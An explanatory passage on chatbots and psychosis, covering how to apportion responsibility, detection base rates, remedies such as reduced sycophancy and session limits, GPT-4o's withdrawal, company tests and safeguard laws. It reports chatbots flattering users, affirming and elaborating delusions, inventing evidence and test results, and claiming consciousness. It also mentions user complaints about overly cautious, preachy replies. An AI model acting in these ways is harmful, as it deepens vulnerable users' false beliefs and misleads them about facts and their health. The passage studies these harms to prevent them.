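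Suppose a man becomes psychotic when three factors are present: an inherited vulnerability, lost sleep and an agreeable chatbot. The chatbot's degree of responsibility depends on how many of the three were needed for the psychosis to occur.

| What is enough for psychosis | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each factor |
|---|---|---|
| Only all three together | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 1 | 1/2 |
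| Any one of the three | 2 | 1/3 |

In the middle row, removing the chatbot alone would not have saved him, because his vulnerability and lost sleep would still have been enough. If he had slept well, removing the chatbot would have saved him. Because the chatbot becomes decisive only after one other change, it gets a score of one half, as do the other two factors. The three scores add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a whole.

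The result depends on how one describes the situation. If the man lost sleep only because he was up all night with the chatbot, then without it he would have slept, and his vulnerability alone would not have made him ill. The chatbot's degree of responsibility then rises from 1/2 to 1. A company and a family could agree about every symptom and still assign different degrees of responsibility because they disagree about why he was awake.

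The measure matches some of people's intuitions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A modified version of the measure was better than a simple but-for rule at predicting how people assigned responsibility to the players. But the players all had much the same job, unlike a company and its user.

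The degree of responsibility does not depend on what a person knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the possible situations and weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

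The same calculation can show how a warning sign changes a company's degree of blame. Suppose that before a conversation begins, the company's staff should expect a 2 percent chance that the chatbot's agreement will be decisive in a breakdown, an 8 percent chance that its degree of responsibility will be 1/2, and a 90 percent chance that it will cause no harm. The degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.06. The user then writes that he hasn't slept for three days and has a secret mission. If the chances are now 30, 50 and 20 percent, the degree of blame for continuing to agree with him is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care less about what someone knew than about what he should have known. Under that standard, a company could not lower its blame by choosing not to look for warning signs.

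Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and each person's alternatives out of their measure, which also doesn't include control or profit. In the two-out-of-three case, the man's inherited vulnerability scores as high as the chatbot, but nobody chose it or made money from it. The company decided how the chatbot would respond and could change this for every user at once. The man may have had some control over his sleep in the first week and almost none by the third.

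When juries divide fault between a company and a user, the percentages have to add up to 100. It would make no sense to divide causes this way, but jurors are comparing how badly each party behaved. They therefore assign no fault to an inherited illness, however much it contributed.

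## Detecting a role and choosing a remedy

By the time a court hears a case, lawyers have collected the transcript and medical records. A company trying to prevent the harm has to choose its chatbot's next reply while the user is waiting, and it knows little about him except what he has typed. His doctor or sister may know him well but have read none of the messages.

### What a company, a doctor and a relative can see

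Suppose the man with the tap water tells a chatbot at two in the morning that the council is drugging him. The company can see the time, the length of the conversation, and whether the idea first appeared in his messages or in the chatbot's. It can't see that he stopped taking his tablets in April. His sister knows he stopped, but she doesn't know he has been talking to a chatbot.

| Role | What a company could see | What only a clinician or relative could know | What would change the classification |
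|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | A false claim that appears first in the chatbot's reply | Whether he had voiced the idea elsewhere, or was already becoming ill | A diary entry or a relative's memory of the same idea from before the chat |
| Amplifying | Growing certainty, longer sessions and later nights, while the chatbot agrees | His diagnosis, his missed medication, and when the illness began | Evidence that he got worse at the same pace in weeks without the chatbot |
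| Elaborating | Names, evidence or plans that the chatbot supplied and he then repeated | Whether he believes the new details and is acting on them | The same details in a book or forum he had read earlier |
| Object | Statements by either side that the chatbot is conscious, divine or hostile | Whether he means it, and how he might react to losing the chatbot | Evidence that he was writing fiction, or that he sees the chatbot only as a messenger |

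A company has its best evidence about elaboration, because its logs contain both sides of the conversation. It has much weaker evidence for telling initiation from amplification, because that distinction depends on the user's life before the conversation. Many of the risk factors that Hudon and Stip list, such as childhood trauma or a family history of psychosis, may never come up in a chat. Others, such as long sessions at night, are easier for the company to see than for a doctor.

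Doctors can learn some of what the company can see by asking the patient. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which chatbots a patient uses, how often, for what, and with what effect on work and relationships. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) also suggests asking how much the patient trusts the chatbot, how far he treats it as a person, and whether he uses it most when he is sleepless, intoxicated or under acute stress. It suggests that doctor and patient read parts of the chat together. Many patients seem willing to raise the subject. In a survey described in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), more than three-quarters of psychologists had patients who had discussed using AI for their mental health.

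### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The technology ethicist Irina Raicu noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, and 0.07 percent of that is 560,000 people a week.

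Rare conditions are hard to detect without many false alarms. Among a million users, 700 would show signs of such a condition. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Shows signs | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 989,307 | 989,342 |

About 6 percent of the flags are correct (665 of 10,658). Among 800 million users, the detector would wrongly flag almost eight million every week. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,500 of the users without signs.

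A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If a second, equally accurate detector examined only the flagged users, it would keep 632 of the true cases and about 100 of the false ones, so 86 percent of its flags would be correct. But two detectors that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a novelist whose narrator hears voices.

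The problem also affects the 0.07 percent figure. If 0.03 percent of users showed signs, and OpenAI's system caught nearly all of them while wrongly flagging 0.04 percent of the rest, it would flag about 0.07 percent of users. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small changes in measurement can shift the estimate considerably. The post gives no error rates for the system, so nobody outside the company can correct the figure. The true number could also be higher, because people who are becoming suspicious of the chatbot may stop telling it things.

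Published classifiers do much worse than the hypothetical one. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the model that labelled the donated chat logs caught 80 percent of the user messages that human judges considered delusional, but a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The logs came from people who had come to harm, and the sample deliberately included many flagged messages. Among ordinary messages, where true cases are far rarer, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

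Detection is more useful in a group at higher risk. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* describes CONNECT, a study developing a way to predict relapse from patients' own symptom reports and automatically collected sensor data. Around half of people relapse within three years of a first psychotic episode. If those relapses were spread evenly, about 0.3 percent of patients would relapse in any one week, and nearly a quarter of the hypothetical detector's alerts would be correct. An alert with those odds would still justify telephoning the patient, but not sending an ambulance.

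### Prayer, fiction and privacy

Some users would be wrongly flagged more often than others. A woman who writes that God told her to forgive her brother is using the ordinary language of her religion. A psychiatrist would ask about her faith before suspecting an illness, but a classifier may have only that sentence as input. The researchers who labelled the donated logs told their model to ignore figurative, hypothetical, fictional and joking statements, yet human judges agreed only moderately about which messages remained after those exclusions. A story can also turn into a belief without any change in the wording, as one donor found.

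People with a psychiatric diagnosis would probably be flagged disproportionately often, since they mention symptoms and medication more. The Danish records showed that some of them use chatbots to learn about their illness or to feel less alone. If they could lose their account over a flag, they would have good reason to hide their symptoms from the chatbot, and perhaps from their doctor.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. The novelist loses little if the chatbot only answers more carefully, but she may lose a great deal if an employee reads her messages or somebody calls the police. Even automatic responses can annoy people. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that this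 became one of the grievances of users who were already campaigning to keep GPT-4o.

Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, because the warning signs are often spread over many conversations. A system would have to link those conversations to detect the signs, and the result would be something close to a psychiatric record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context" that combines safety signals from separate conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. A similar system for delusions would need to store beliefs that are usually harmless and legal, including religious ones.

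### Less flattery for everyone

When a chatbot initiates a belief, there may be nothing to detect beforehand, so a remedy has to apply to every user. The usual proposal is to make chatbots less sycophantic.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how easily a company can miss sycophancy in a model. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before the release. The update did well on its other tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy and to consider blocking releases over problems with a model's personality.

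Approval from users was a misleading signal here, because the people a flattering chatbot is misleading may be among its most satisfied customers.

Studies of reduced flattery in healthy people have had mixed results. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people whose chatbot affirmed their views ended up no more certain than people whose chatbot stayed neutral. Telling a persuasive chatbot to use only accurate claims had a clearer effect, cutting the rise in conspiracy belief by about two-thirds. A company worried about initiation should therefore probably give at least as much attention to false claims as to compliments. Nobody has measured whether either change prevents a first delusion. Companies reasonably assume that it does, but testing this would require a very large number of users.

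### Limits on long sessions, and plans made in advance

Amplification takes time, and a long night of conversation also deprives the user of sleep. OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend such reminders along with "sleep nudges". In its guide, the American Psychological Association advises people to limit their use so that it doesn't replace sleep, work or time with other people.

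A reminder is a weak intervention for someone who is already absorbed. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in three weeks. One reminder for every three hours would have given him about a hundred, but he kept asking for a reality check and accepting the reassurance he got. A firm limit would be harder to ignore, but it could also cut off a frightened person at night or send them to another company's chatbot. The effect of these measures on people with delusions is assumed, but researchers could test it without exposing anyone to a dangerous chatbot, by randomly giving some heavy users earlier or firmer limits and then following their sleep and symptoms.

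Some psychiatric patients write an advance statement while they are well, saying how they want to be treated in a crisis. Morrin and colleagues propose a digital version for chatbots, for people who know they are at risk. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) explains that the patient, ideally with a clinician, would write instructions listing the themes of earlier delusions and the first signs of relapse, and would give the chatbot permission to step in gently if these returned. The patient could also write a message for the chatbot to show then.

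After he has recovered, the man with the tap water might write, "If I start asking about sedatives in the water, remind me that I was sure of this last year and was ill. Ask whether I've slept, and tell me to ring my sister."

This avoids much of the trouble with detection, because he has agreed to the monitoring, he is far more likely than the average user to relapse, and the chatbot has to recognise only his own warning signs. He may also listen to his own words even if he distrusts his doctors.

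But he could delete the instructions as soon as he became ill, or come to believe that the council had written them. The chatbot might also follow them for ten messages and then gradually stop over the next hundred. Storing a list of old delusions in a chatbot's memory is also risky, because if the memory system kept the theme but dropped the warning, the plan could help bring the delusion back.

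Morrin and colleagues say such tools urgently need trials. In the closest case so far, the 19-year-old who talked to Noah agreed to delete his chat history and limit his use. He later told Palaniyappan and Krishnadas that he was disappointed in the chatbot for misleading him about his medication. This suggests that the discussions changed his view of the chatbot, but his medication changed at the same time. Shah and Morrin suggest exploring a plan to restrict acutely ill patients' access to chatbots altogether, though the evidence for that is no better.

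### Declining to extend a false story

A chatbot can avoid elaborating a delusion without deciding whether its user is ill. It can decline to invent a motive for the neighbours, name the chemical or report a test that it never ran. This becomes difficult late in a conversation, when it has already done these things. In the donated logs, a chatbot's own earlier statements did more than anything else to keep delusional content going, so removing them is a promising remedy. The company could do this by starting a fresh context that leaves out the earlier conversation.

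Brooks did this by accident when he described his discovery to Gemini from the beginning. His belief then collapsed, but this is only one case, and he was already having doubts.

A fresh start also removes the evidence that something is wrong. GPT-5.2 gave safer replies to the fictional patient Lee when it had his history, because the history made his illness obvious. Ideally a chatbot would keep the warning signs and discard the invented story, but the two are hard to separate when the user's distress is about the story.

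The alternative is to train a chatbot to recover by noticing that its earlier replies were wrong and saying so. Companies test this. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the company's hardest tests are typically very long conversations into which it has inserted bad replies from earlier models. The new model has to answer well even though those replies appear to be its own.

The chatbot's recovery may not be enough for the user, who still has its earlier replies. Brooks had a name for his theory, a set of test results and a file of warnings he had already sent. A chatbot that suddenly says "I can't support this" does not undo any of that. The corrections that worked in the conspiracy experiments came only minutes after the false claims. For elaboration, researchers have measured better replies and quick correction of new beliefs, but not a user's recovery from an established delusion.

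### Claims of sentience and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

For the object role, a company can train its chatbot not to claim feelings or consciousness. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for this. Warm versions of the chatbot that claimed to have had experiences left people believing somewhat more in AI consciousness than cold versions did, but the versions also differed in other ways. Nobody has tested whether removing such claims prevents delusions about chatbots.

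Users also become attached to chatbots that have never claimed to be alive, and withdrawing such a chatbot can hurt its users. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice, with very different amounts of warning.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases it |
| Late April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic update |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it as the default, and most users lose access to it |
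| Within days | OpenAI restores it for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT but stays available to programmers |

The August removal came almost without notice. Wu reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the presentation of GPT-5. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study of 1,482 posts from the protest that followed, Lai (2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable. Lai's figures support this for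 many of the posts, but some people had a practical complaint, including one who ran a creative business around GPT-4o and lost it overnight.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media, so the 27 percent can't be applied to users in general. Grief of this kind also isn't in itself a delusion, since a person can miss a chatbot's manner while knowing that it is software. The posts don't show which few people believed, as Alexander Taylor did, that a company had killed someone.

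By the time of the second withdrawal, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). With hundreds of millions of users on the service, that is still likely to be several hundred thousand people, and they were probably the most attached. OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice and pointed to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Some users responded by building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lai describes earlier research on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate. Users who thought their companion could be moved tried to recreate it elsewhere, while others mourned it as a death.

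Recreating a withdrawn model defeats part of the purpose of withdrawing it. GPT-4o supported delusions more than its successors in most tests, and a home-made version that uses it through the API lacks whatever safeguards ChatGPT had added. But keeping a risky model available because people are attached to it would prolong their exposure to whatever is harming them.

A company withdrawing a chatbot might give users longer notice, let them save old conversations, and avoid jokes about death. These steps are sensible, but their effect is assumed. Lai found that posts describing the loss of choice in stronger terms were more likely to mention users' rights. That finding concerns protest, so it doesn't show whether the steps would protect users' health.

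The retirement made everyone who still used GPT-4o in ChatGPT stop on the same day. OpenAI could therefore compare the rate of possible emergencies among those users before and after that day, and with the rate among similar people who had already changed models. A temporary rise followed by a fall would suggest that the withdrawal was painful but removed a sustaining cause.

### What the companies' tests measure

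Since late 2025, companies' system cards, which describe a new model's tests, have begun to cover delusions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and for mental health, including isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. The results depend heavily on who grades the replies and which conversations they grade. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as following OpenAI's guidelines 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version, so failures fell by about 89 percent. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65 percent in live traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies.

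These three figures use different baselines, so they can't be ranked. The 27 percent was bound to be low because OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to draw bad replies. The clinicians' judgement is the most reassuring evidence because it doesn't depend on an automated grader, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Later cards follow the same approach. The GPT-6 Astra card reports how often replies stay within OpenAI's rules in conversations that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2026) scores "encouragement of user delusion" on a relative scale, which shows whether one Claude model does it less than another but not how often either does it. Newer models aren't always better. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports some worse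 replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, but that change may not reach people who use the model through another company's app.

Nearly all of these tests grade chatbots' replies. OpenAI also tracks how often signs of risk appear in live conversations, which comes closer to measuring the effect on users. But a falling rate could mean that users are recovering, that they have learned to hide their beliefs, or that the most deluded users have left.

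### The danger of flat contradiction

Several of these remedies require a chatbot to disagree with its user, which might make things worse. Before cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis appeared in the early 1990s, many clinicians feared that addressing a delusion directly would strengthen it, according to *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American that challenging someone's beliefs directly can make them defensive and distrustful. A user can also leave a chatbot conversation far more easily than a patient can leave a ward.

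Clinicians nevertheless routinely question delusions. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care* analysed 14 meetings with newly admitted patients. In at least 12 of them, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed, explored how the belief affected the patient's life, and challenged it or offered another explanation. Questioning the delusion is also part of the therapy developed in the 1990s. *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta‐Synthesis of Service User's Experiences* reports that patients who had been through this therapy found the process depended on trust and safety.

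The evidence therefore counts against blunt contradiction by a stranger, but not against disagreement in general. Agreement is no safer, and Morrin also advises relatives not to endorse the belief. A user may trust a chatbot that has agreed for weeks, but if it then reverses itself, tampering is an obvious explanation. Torres explained away a warning this way, and Ms A, whose second episode came after ChatGPT had become less agreeable, thought it was "phishing" her.

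OpenAI's post includes a sample reply meant to avoid both errors. The user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and allows that what he saw in the sky may be unexplained. The reply therefore contradicts the most harmful claim and leaves the rest alone. It then suggests breathing exercises, a doctor, a friend and a crisis line. Its weaknesses are that it tells him his fear means he is "paying very close attention", which a man watching for aircraft might take as praise, and that it ends by inviting him to keep talking. Clinicians helped OpenAI design such replies, but the post includes no evidence of what deluded users do after reading them.

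Correction is probably less risky while a belief is still new, as it was in the conspiracy experiments. If a chatbot politely disagrees in the first week, it might not need to confront the user weeks later.

### Safeguard laws

Lawmakers have concentrated on suicide and children. California's companion-chatbot act, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required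 similar reminders for users of any age since November 2025.

Neither law requires a procedure for delusions. The reminders that a chatbot isn't human also don't address what most people with delusions about a chatbot get wrong. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly believed that Gemini was a conscious AI held captive near an airport, and a notice that Gemini was not human would not have contradicted that belief. A more relevant notice would say that the program has no hidden self, can't be imprisoned and invents things, though nobody has shown that this would help either.

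From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. These reports won't show what happened to the users. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that companies also report harmful events after a product's release, much as drug makers do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that several states have also restricted the use of AI for mental health care. Those laws would not have covered Brooks's conversations, which were about mathematics.

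### Whether a safeguard needs to know the role

A company can judge most of its chatbot's replies without diagnosing the user. When ChatGPT told Brooks that it had broken an encryption system, the statement was false whether he was healthy, manic or writing a novel. The company can check replies for invented evidence, unsupported praise and claims of consciousness. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because bad replies are much more common than psychotic users, and a false alarm leads to one duller answer instead of a suspicion of mental illness.

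Treating everyone alike has drawbacks, because people ask chatbots for fiction, flattery and role-play, and most of them come to no harm. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses", which users had complained about too. A novelist needs a chatbot that will extend a false story. The chatbot could ask her whether the story is fiction, and ask again if she starts to write about it as though it were happening to her.

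The chatbot's role matters more as the remedy becomes more drastic. Taking a chatbot away from a man with schizophrenia may do little if he was ill long before he used it, and may do harm if he believes it is alive. If he has stopped using it and his doctor is deciding whether he still needs antipsychotics, the doctor has to know whether he was ill before he started using it. These decisions concern one person, and a clinician can make them slowly, with his medical history and his family's help.

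A company can also use the roles to decide what to change in its chatbot. It can't reliably classify each user, but with permission it could trace a few hundred false beliefs back to where they began. If most started with the chatbot, the company would look for the training that makes it produce such claims unprompted. If most started with the user and grew over several weeks, it would do better to change memory and session length first.
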